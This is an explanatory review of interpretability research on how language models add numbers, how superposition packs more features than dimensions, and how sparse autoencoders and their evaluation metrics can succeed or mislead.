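In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of how learned features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The graph showed that the model estimates the size of the answer and computes its last digit in parallel.

On the approximate path, features for "roughly 36" and "roughly 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Another path has intermediate precision.

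The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The researchers explain why the model needs such entries. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough, and each of the two numbers contributes to that sum separately. Suppose a feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3. The weighted sums for 1+3 and 2+4 have the same combined total as those for 1+4 and 2+3, so the feature must also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which equals 5. This means no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

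The researchers checked the graph by reversing the sign of chosen features. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6+6, but Claude answered 91. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

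The entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text without a plus sign. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Another is a table of astronomical observations, where the model predicts the minute at which a measurement ended. To explain addition in Claude completely, researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises that these texts call for addition and how it finds the numbers to add. This problem doesn't arise with the one-layer network, because all its inputs are sums.

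### Rules and waves in the same neurons

The helix and heuristics accounts partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a rule, but its activity is also a wave with period 2. A preference for one final digit has period 10, and a range such as 150 to 180 is part of a slower wave. Anthropic's researchers similarly described the two paths they found as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock. But they also found important features that waves do not describe well, such as one for sums that begin with 95.

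Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the most detailed test so far. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" This is modular addition with a modulus of 12, and earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle. Feucht and colleagues found that the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, as in an ordinary sum, and converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than adding angles on that circle as the one-layer network would. When they copied part of the layer 18 state from month questions into unrelated sums, the model gave the number they predicted, such as 14, or that number plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and it never named a month. The extra 100 makes sense if the model stores the sum on circles, since 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle whose period divides 100.

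They traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When they instead set all the other neurons in the layer to zero, accuracy was still 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's output is a direction in the plane of its group's circle, and a group's outputs add up to an arrow that points at the sum.

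The period-2 group has two neurons. One is active when an even number and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Each looks like a heuristic on its own, but together they supply one component of a wave-based representation. Without them, the model's predictions spread to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. At least for these neurons, the heuristic and wave-based accounts describe the same mechanism at different levels.

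Llama's type of MLP may also help with the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In the month, weekday and hour questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one weighted sum that responds to the starting point, a, and another that responds to the number being added, b. These neurons can multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which a ReLU neuron can't do. But in ordinary addition, both weighted sums respond to both numbers, so their roles are less distinct.

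This explanation still has gaps. The drop from 95% to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods. To steer the model's answers through the waves, they had to make the waves ten times their normal size. They did not study how the model turns 14 into February, and they do not assume that other models work the same way.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, group neurons by digit instead ("modular" here means built from separate modules). In one example, they gave a model 347 + 231 (578) and replaced the activity of its units-digit neurons with their activity on 261 + 512 (773). The output became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%,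 15% and 33.5%. The main experiments used only sums without carries.

Processing digits separately is compatible with representing numbers as waves, since the last digit repeats every 10 numbers. But Baeumel and colleagues' three digit circuits for addition together take up an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, compared with Nikankin and colleagues' 1.5%. The selection method probably explains much of this difference. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity distinguishes one digit problem from another, whereas Nikankin and colleagues selected those that changed the answer when patched. Many neurons can carry information about a digit without much affecting the answer.

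### Writing the answer one digit at a time

Some models split numbers into single digits and have to write the first digit of the answer before the others, although it may depend on a carry from the last. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that two such models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, look only one digit ahead to decide whether there is a carry. This works for 147 + 293, where 4 + 9 produces a carry whatever the units are, but fails for 147 + 255, where 4 + 5 is exactly 9 and the carry depends on the units.

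On this account, the models should guess the first digit when the middle digits add up to 9 and get it right otherwise. If the 19 possible digit sums are treated as equally likely, the predicted accuracy for the first digit is 97.4%. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma reached 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. However, 9 is the most common sum of two digits. If digits are evenly distributed, it occurs one time in ten and the predicted accuracy falls to 95%, so the match is less precise than it looks. Five small test sets with different patterns of carries provide more convincing evidence. Both models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the middle digits add up to 9, and succeeded in the other three.

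Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as one token, and probes could read all three digits from its activations at once. The helix and heuristics accounts both come from studies of models that also write multi-digit answers as single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for models that work digit by digit.

### Comparison with the one-layer network

Only the one-layer network has a formula for its logits that researchers have checked against every possible input. For the language models, the closest equivalents are the effect of patching in a fitted state, the performance of a circuit, and accuracy after an ablation. These percentages measure different things, so a higher number in one row of the table does not mean a better explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, ran their patching experiments only on problems the model had answered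 correctly. This leaves out about a fifth of the sums for GPT-J, whereas the one-layer network makes almost no errors.

| Model and account | Units found | How much they explain | Inputs covered | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, Nanda and colleagues | 5 frequencies; 433 of 512 neurons fit a single frequency | 95% of the variance in the logits | All 12,769 pairs | How the neurons multiply; 79 neurons that fit less well |
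| GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark | A nine-term helix; 20 of 448 heads, 11 of 28 MLPs, 1% of neurons | No figure for logit variance; the helix has 86% of the effect of the real state | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99, with patching on samples | How two helices become one; extra structure used in other tasks |
| Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues | About 200 neurons per layer for each operation | No figure for logit variance; faithfulness of 0.96 with whole MLP layers | Samples with operands from 0 to 300 | 9% of the top neurons; why particular sums fail |
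| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic | Features on approximate and exact paths | No single figure | One sum traced in detail; features plotted over 10,000 sums | How the model recognises that a text calls for addition |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues | 28 neurons in one layer, in six groups by period | No figure for logit variance; 86% accuracy with only these neurons active in that layer, against 95% normally | Sums of numbers from 1 to 100; months, weekdays and hours | Neurons with long periods; how 14 becomes February |

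## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A language model adds 36 and 59 in the same residual stream that it uses for grammar, geography and code. In GPT-2 small, that stream has 768 dimensions, and the vocabulary alone has about 50,000 tokens. A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If the model gives each feature its own direction and represents more than 768 features, the directions can't all be perpendicular. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition, and it is a leading explanation of why a language model's activations are much harder to read than those of the modular addition network.

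### Overlapping directions

Let Wᵢ be the direction of feature i, and xᵢ its strength on a given input. The activation vector is then a sum:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

A later part of the network can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with Wᵢ, which measures how far h extends in that direction. If all the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the result is exactly xᵢ. If Wᵢ overlaps with Wⱼ, the result also includes an error, called interference, equal to xⱼ multiplied by the overlap, Wᵢ·Wⱼ.

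*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Every feature must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to within a stated error. Without the recovery condition, a network would count as representing any number of features, even along directions that nothing could tell apart. The overlap condition excludes features that share neurons but don't interfere with each other, which can look like superposition. For example, two features might have perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the axes separates the features completely.

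Feature directions can overlap even when there are enough dimensions for every feature, so Shi and colleagues separately count the recoverable features per dimension. That count cannot exceed one if the directions are perpendicular.

### When sharing a dimension pays

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a very simple network learns to pack features in this way. Its input x is a list of n invented features. Each is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

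h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads h along each of those same directions, and the bias b adds a learned constant to each reading. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the researchers choose:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over all features and inputs

Storing another feature removes the error of leaving it out, but adds interference with the features already there. Without the ReLU, storing more than m features is never worthwhile, so the network keeps the m most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. The ReLU changes this because it replaces negative readings with zero. No feature in this model is ever negative, so when only one feature is active, negative interference with the others causes no error.

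The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store feature A in the positive direction and feature B in the negative direction, so that h = A − B. It decodes a positive h as A and a negative h as B, and fails only when both are active and cancel out. Shi and colleagues calculate the average error when each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Storing A alone and always decoding B as zero gives an error of p. Storing both gives 2p², because the network gets both features wrong whenever both are active. At p = 1%, sharing the dimension cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

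The nonlinearity is essential because the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

Whether a network stores a feature depends on the feature's importance as well as its rarity. In a network with two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. Depending on this ratio and on how rarely the features were active, the network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt. In a larger network with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network stored only the top five.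 As they became rarer, it began to store less important features as opposite pairs, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions for longer. When the features were very rare, all of them shared dimensions.

### Five features in two dimensions

For five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the best two-dimensional arrangement Elhage and colleagues found is a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and non-neighbouring ones are 144° apart. Suppose each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and the bias is −0.447. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, its reading is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Each neighbour receives 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447, which the bias cancels. The other two features get negative readings, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the network recovers the input perfectly.

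Other inputs go less well:

| Active features | Feature 1 reads | Feature 2 reads | Feature 3 reads | Feature 4 reads | Feature 5 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, at half strength | 0.276 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows the worst kind of error. Features 1 and 3 each lower the other's reading by 1.171, so both appear absent, and feature 2, which lies between them, appears present when it isn't. In the last row, the five directions cancel, so h is the same whether all five features are present or none are, and no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

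Whether these errors matter depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.1% of inputs. Among inputs with at least one active feature, only one in fifty has a second. If each is active on 30% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 47%, so the pentagon is a poor way to store them.

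The pentagon also shows how superposition misleads someone who reads the weights. The network only has to copy each feature, so the task involves no relationship between them. But the product WᵀW, which gives the connection from each input feature to each output, contains a weight of 0.447 from feature 1 to each neighbour and −1.171 to each non-neighbour. These weights are by-products of the packing, but an analyst could conclude from them that feature 1 strongly suppresses features 3 and 4. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such weights "a central issue" for anyone who wants to describe a model's circuits in general rather than explain one output. Their main reason for studying attribution graphs, like the one for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, was to avoid these weights. Each graph covers a single prompt, so an analyst can ignore connections between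 features that aren't active.

Elhage and colleagues also found other regular shapes. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the network often arranged features in opposite pairs, which give each feature half a dimension, or in triangles, which give each two thirds. They thought the geometry was perhaps "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to their model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, but the Redwood group found that the boundaries between storing, sharing and dropping features looked quite different with other activation functions. The trade-off between storing more features and tolerating interference is the part most likely to carry over to real networks.

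### Why modular addition escapes it

The modular addition network needs only about ten directions to represent a number: a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions, so these directions don't need to overlap.

Ten overlapping features would also interfere with one another on every input, because every input contains both numbers and the cosines and sines that represent them are almost never zero. When Elhage and colleagues trained their network on groups of features that always occur together, it represented the members of each group in perpendicular directions wherever there were enough dimensions.

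This argument counts the waves as features, but the count depends on which description of the network is right. If each of the 113 numbers counted as a feature instead, the network would represent 113 features in about ten dimensions and would look heavily superposed.

Ordinary text, by contrast, refers to a huge number of people, places, products and phrases, nearly all of which are absent from nearly every passage. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned facts about several of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A model that reserved a dimension for each such person would soon run out of dimensions, and each reserved dimension would almost always be unused.

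Features can share dimensions with less interference in high-dimensional spaces than the pentagon suggests. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.036, so one active feature barely disturbs the reading of another. These disturbances partly cancel, but they still add up. If 100 other features were active at full strength, their combined interference would typically be about 0.36. A model can therefore tolerate a vast number of features much more easily if only a few are active at once.

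### How much a layer can store

Mathematicians have studied this problem for decades as compressed sensing, the recovery of a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. The width required depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 proof by Garg and colleagues for a decoder that is one fixed linear map and must work for every combination of active features. The required width grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the number of possible features, so going from 10 active features to 20 takes about four times the width. Given suitable feature directions, a decoder that searches for a small set of features that could have produced h needs only about twice the width for the same increase.

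A single network layer can't run such a search, so results of this kind give an upper limit on what it could recover. Elhage and colleagues used one such result to show that their network can't store exponentially many features if each is active a fixed share of the time. Adding features then also increases the number active at once, so the limit grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Making each feature ten times rarer, so that it is active 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, raises the limit by a factor of nearly seven.

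### Computing with overlapping features

In the examples so far, the features already exist, and the network only has to compress and recover them. An MLP layer also has to compute new features, and if there are more of these than neurons, each neuron has to take part in several computations.

To test whether a network can learn to do this, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. Each neuron served just one feature when the features were common but many when they were very rare, and even then the network gave useful approximations.

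In a related network, the researchers found a neuron that takes feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, then sends its output to A's answer with weight ½ and to B's with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to A's answer but also adds 4 to B's. If B is −1, the activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to B's answer and only ¼ to A's. Nearly all the interference therefore falls on B's answer. A second neuron pushes that answer below zero whenever A would inflate it, and the final ReLU removes the negative value. An analyst has to know about both neurons to understand what either one does.

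A theoretical construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024), described by Shi and colleagues, goes much further. It computes, for every pair of features, whether both are present. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the input features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. To check a particular pair, a decoder averages the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both features. Other active features can also activate some of those neurons, but the errors stay small if few features are active. No single neuron is responsible for any one pair, and removing one would slightly affect the results for many pairs.

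Computing features is still much more demanding than storing them. If only a few features are active at once, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that if a network of fixed depth and limited numerical precision must be adaptable to compute any chosen list of such pairs, the number of pairs it can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of its width. Hänni and colleagues' construction can exceed this limit because the limit doesn't apply to a network specialised for one fixed list.

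These results concern what weights could do and don't show that training finds such weights. Some apply only to implausibly large networks. One of Hänni and colleagues' bounds contains a factor that reaches about 25 billion for a million features. Evidence from trained networks is scarce, and researchers dispute whether one small network really computed more functions than it had neurons. Hänni and colleagues also showed that suitable layers with random weights already contain enough information to read off the combination of every pair of features. A probe that finds a combined feature in a real model may therefore have found something that the model did not learn to compute and does not use.

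### Evidence from language models

In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues list superposition among its "core hypotheses". It is hard to confirm mainly because the definition requires a list of the features and their directions. Researchers have that list for an artificial model, because they invented the features, but nobody has one for a language model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which proposes a way to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms, uses Elhage and colleagues' artificial model as a test case because the right answer is known to be the columns of W.

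The most direct evidence for superposition is that GPT-2 small can tell 50,000 tokens apart using embeddings with only 768 dimensions. If each token's identity is a feature, the model's embedding stores these features in superposition. This is the easiest case, because each position holds exactly one token, so no two of these features are ever active together. It doesn't show how the model represents what it later works out from context.

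In real networks, researchers had seen many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to only one. Elhage and colleagues found that both kinds formed in their model. They also found that neurons in a language model's first MLP layer often respond to an extreme mix of unrelated things. That layer plausibly distinguishes, for example, "die" in English from "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Such features are very rare, and their model predicts that rare features share neurons the most.

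Mixed neurons have other possible causes. A rotation produces them without any overlap between feature directions, as in the example of two neurons at 45°. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, when random starting weights place two features on the same neuron and training doesn't separate them. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

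A third line of evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with about 34 million directions on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that were. Anthropic has not published the model's width, but residual streams have at most tens of thousands of dimensions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

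Those figures are what superposition predicts, and many of the directions correspond to recognisable things such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But the researchers set the size of the dictionary, so the method would have returned more directions than dimensions whether or not the model used superposition. The method also assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions. The result shows that this assumption works for much of the activation, but up to 35% of the variance remains unexplained.

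Liu and colleagues (2025) made a more quantitative prediction, which Shi and colleagues review. If features are spread evenly over all directions in a model of width m, their average squared overlap is 1/m. Liu and colleagues argue that the part of the loss caused by this overlap should also fall as 1/m, which is an exponent of 1. In published language models, they found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to the prediction, but they treated tokens as the features and measured overlap only in the final matrix that produces the logits. Loss could also fall with width at a similar rate for other reasons.

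Mixture-of-experts language models use only a fraction of their neurons for each token, so having many specialised neurons takes less computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected these models to show less superposition, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this.

There is therefore strong evidence that language models represent more things than they have dimensions, at least in their embeddings. The evidence is weaker for the larger claim that most of what a model learns is stored as rare features, each with one direction that overlaps with others.

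### Features that are not single directions

Some features don't fit that form. The helix that GPT-J uses for numbers takes nine quantities to describe, and language models arrange the months in a circle. Shi and colleagues cite other examples of quantities that vary along curves and concepts that span several dimensions.

In these shapes, overlap between directions can carry useful information. On the period-10 circle, numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 7 are 36° apart, so their directions have a cosine of about 0.81. This overlap is useful to a model that adds by combining angles, because it records that 6 and 7 are next to each other. If "ends in 6" and "ends in 7" were separate features in superposition, the same overlap would be severe interference, which a good decoder would be designed to remove. A method that splits the circle into ten separate directions can describe every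 number correctly and still lose the structure that makes addition work.

The twelve months could be twelve features that share two dimensions or a single two-dimensional feature, and it isn't always clear which description is right. Prieto and colleagues (2026) found that toy models trained on correlated features can produce circles and clusters like those in language models. In their models, related features overlap in ways that help reconstruct one another, so superposition is one way a circle can arise. Researchers do not know how common such shapes are in language models.

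## Polysemantic neurons and the search for better units

Superposition describes how a whole layer represents features, while polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of neuron 1929 in ResNet50, an image classifier, which responds strongly both to lipstick and to wild boars. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing the neuron's activation must also affect behaviour related to both concepts. Ablating such a neuron to test its role in one behaviour therefore disturbs another.

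Deciding whether two properties are unrelated takes judgement. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), by Scherlis and colleagues, points out that the answer is clear when the inputs are independent random variables. The question is harder to settle for text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% of GPT-2 neurons most active on positive film reviews with the 30% most active on negative ones. The two sets overlapped by more than 60%, which the paper counts as a high degree of polysemanticity. But random sets of that size would overlap by about 30%, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would belong to both.

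*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found another way to overcount polysemantic neurons. When a standard measure flagged a neuron as polysemantic on ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated it shared a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in both finance and geography may simply detect the word. The 57% applies only to inputs with ambiguous words, so the size of the error on ordinary text is unknown.

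### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must help represent several features, which makes them polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent feature A along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and feature B along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). Each neuron helps represent both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons.

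| Active features, each at strength 10 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | −6 | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 14 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Both neurons are mixed, yet a dot product recovers each feature exactly, because the features are merely rotated against the neuron axes.

The example works because neuron 2 can go negative. A ReLU would turn its −6 into 0, so when only B is present, the readings would be 4.8 for A and 6.4 for B. Rotation would then cause errors, so training would favor features that line up with neurons. A space has a privileged basis if the architecture singles out its axes in this way. MLP activations have one because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has none, so there is no reason to expect its individual entries to be meaningful. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*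 (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, points out that even with a privileged basis, a network can represent features as combinations of neurons.

Neurons can also become polysemantic through accidents of training. Shi and colleagues explain that if two features start out on the same neuron, noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there. The review by Bereska and Gavves describes another hypothesis, that noise such as dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) favours spreading each feature over several neurons. The cause affects the search for better units. If the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, finding the right axes is enough to separate them, but superposition requires finding more directions than there are dimensions.

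This is only a small problem in the one-layer addition network. Nanda and colleagues describe its computation as mostly aligned with the neurons. Yip and colleagues found that for most neurons a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the input to the ReLU and over 98% of the variance in the output weights, so they could sort the neurons by frequency and study each group separately. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) tracks how this pattern forms during training in a two-layer network. Each neuron lost all its frequencies but one, and the surviving frequencies were spread almost evenly over the neurons.

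*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training does not always lead a network with only one neuron to settle on a single frequency. An earlier theorem that predicts single-frequency neurons assumes the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons for modulus p. When p is 113, that minimum is 448, and Nanda and colleagues' network has 512.

Even the small model's tidy neurons are monosemantic only if a frequency counts as a feature. A neuron with frequency k = 14 responds almost equally to 1, 9, 17 and 25. Without the Fourier analysis, it would seem to respond to several separate numbers.

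### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can handle superposition because their learned dictionaries contain more directions than the activations have dimensions. To train one, researchers record activations from one place in a finished model, leave that model's weights alone, and train the SAE on the recordings. For each activation vector h:

1. The encoder computes a strength for every dictionary entry, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc). Most strengths should be zero.
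2. The decoder adds up the entries' directions dᵢ, weighted by those strengths, to give a reconstruction ĥ = b_dec + Σ zᵢdᵢ.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce the loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct h well by using thousands of entries at once, which would explain nothing. Templeton and colleagues include the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, in the penalty because the SAE could otherwise avoid it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

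The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If h contains one feature of strength 10 and λ is 2, the SAE minimises (10 − z)² + 2z, which gives a strength of 9. A later design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, which avoids this underestimate.

The result is a dictionary of unlabelled directions. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the description. A second model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the direction, and the model's success rate serves as the direction's interpretability score.

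Transcoders apply the same idea to a computation. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its entries represent steps in the MLP's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. Anthropic's attribution graphs use these entries as their units. Cross-layer transcoders require a lot of compute because they are so large. According to a formula from Barez and colleagues, a full set for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries 32 times as wide as the residual stream, would have about 300 billion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as the model.

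### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a one-layer language model and found monosemantic features for things such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. Both correspond to recognisable sets of tokens, so the researchers could calculate how much more likely those tokens were when the corresponding feature was active. Nobody knew yet whether the method would work on a large model.

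Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024 that it did, at least in that it produced recognisable entries. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Many entries responded to the same thing in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. One was active on passages about a bridge that every train line has to cross, the rail tunnel under San Francisco Bay, and an aqueduct. The researchers could also steer the model by changing an entry's strength.

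The rarer a concept was, the larger a dictionary had to be to contain an entry for it. But the larger dictionaries wasted more of their capacity. In the researchers' sample, 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features captured the model's computations.

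### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

One reason for doubt is that the entries depend on the dictionary's size. An entry for "bank" in a small SAE may split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. Barez and colleagues count this as an improvement when the new entries are more coherent, but splitting can also produce entries that detect only a particular word. A larger dictionary doesn't reliably help. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that 18% to 32% of the active entries in each layer of GPT-2 failed to distinguish different senses of a word, and that a dictionary with 128,000 entries did about as badly as one with 32,000.

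Absorption is harder to notice. An entry for "starts with S" may be active on most words that start with S but not on "short", because a separate entry for "short" also represents the initial S. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the word "short" contains two perpendicular features, "starts with S" and "short", each with strength 1. Using a separate entry for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" entry points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector alone with strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but anyone who uses the "starts with S" entry to detect words that start with S will miss "short".

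Absorption loses no information, though, since the "short" entry still contains the "starts with S" direction. Researchers can also find absorption by training a probe for the general concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds but the entry for that concept doesn't. This only helps with concepts they already thought to look for, and SAEs are appealing because they might find the others.

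Dictionaries also vary with the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same activations often share fewer than half their entries. Frequent, clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. If the directions overlap heavily, different sparse combinations can add up to the same activation vector, and nothing in the training objective favors the one the model uses.

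Related entries form broader clusters that are more stable, and researchers can combine the results of several seeds if they have the resources. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a dictionary as one valid approximation among several. That is reasonable when using an SAE for exploration, but it gives up the idea that the entries are the model's own units. In 2026, Miller and colleagues instead trained the language model and the SAE together, constraining the dictionary directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to identify, but they belong to a modified model.

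### Unexplained error and misleading scores

SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained, and such errors add up across layers. When researchers replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the output of a cross-layer transcoder, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE's loss falls steadily with more training compute, so larger dictionaries should help. Researchers can also make the reconstruction exact on a given prompt by adding the error back as an extra term, but nobody knows how to interpret that term.

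A small reconstruction error wouldn't prove that the dictionary entries are right, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, with dictionaries of exactly the right size. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (one recovered 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

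This is a severe test because, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions, interference typically amounts to 45% of a feature's strength, whereas a language model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions to spread it over. But TopK's success in the first setting shows that the features were recoverable there, and the variance explained did not indicate that the other three had missed them.

Interpretability scores have a similar weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on copies of those models with randomized weights. The random copies can't predict text, yet in many settings their SAE entries scored about as well as those of the trained models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave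 a word a new random embedding each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues suggest an explanation more favorable to SAEs. Text already has sparse structure, and a random network may simply pass it on, in which case the SAE correctly describes a network that does very little. In the trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random copies they stayed tied to one or a few. The score doesn't measure this difference. The gap in scores was larger in the smallest models, and the 2023 study of a one-layer language model had also found that interpretability scores separated trained from random networks, so a check that works on a toy language model can fail on a larger one.

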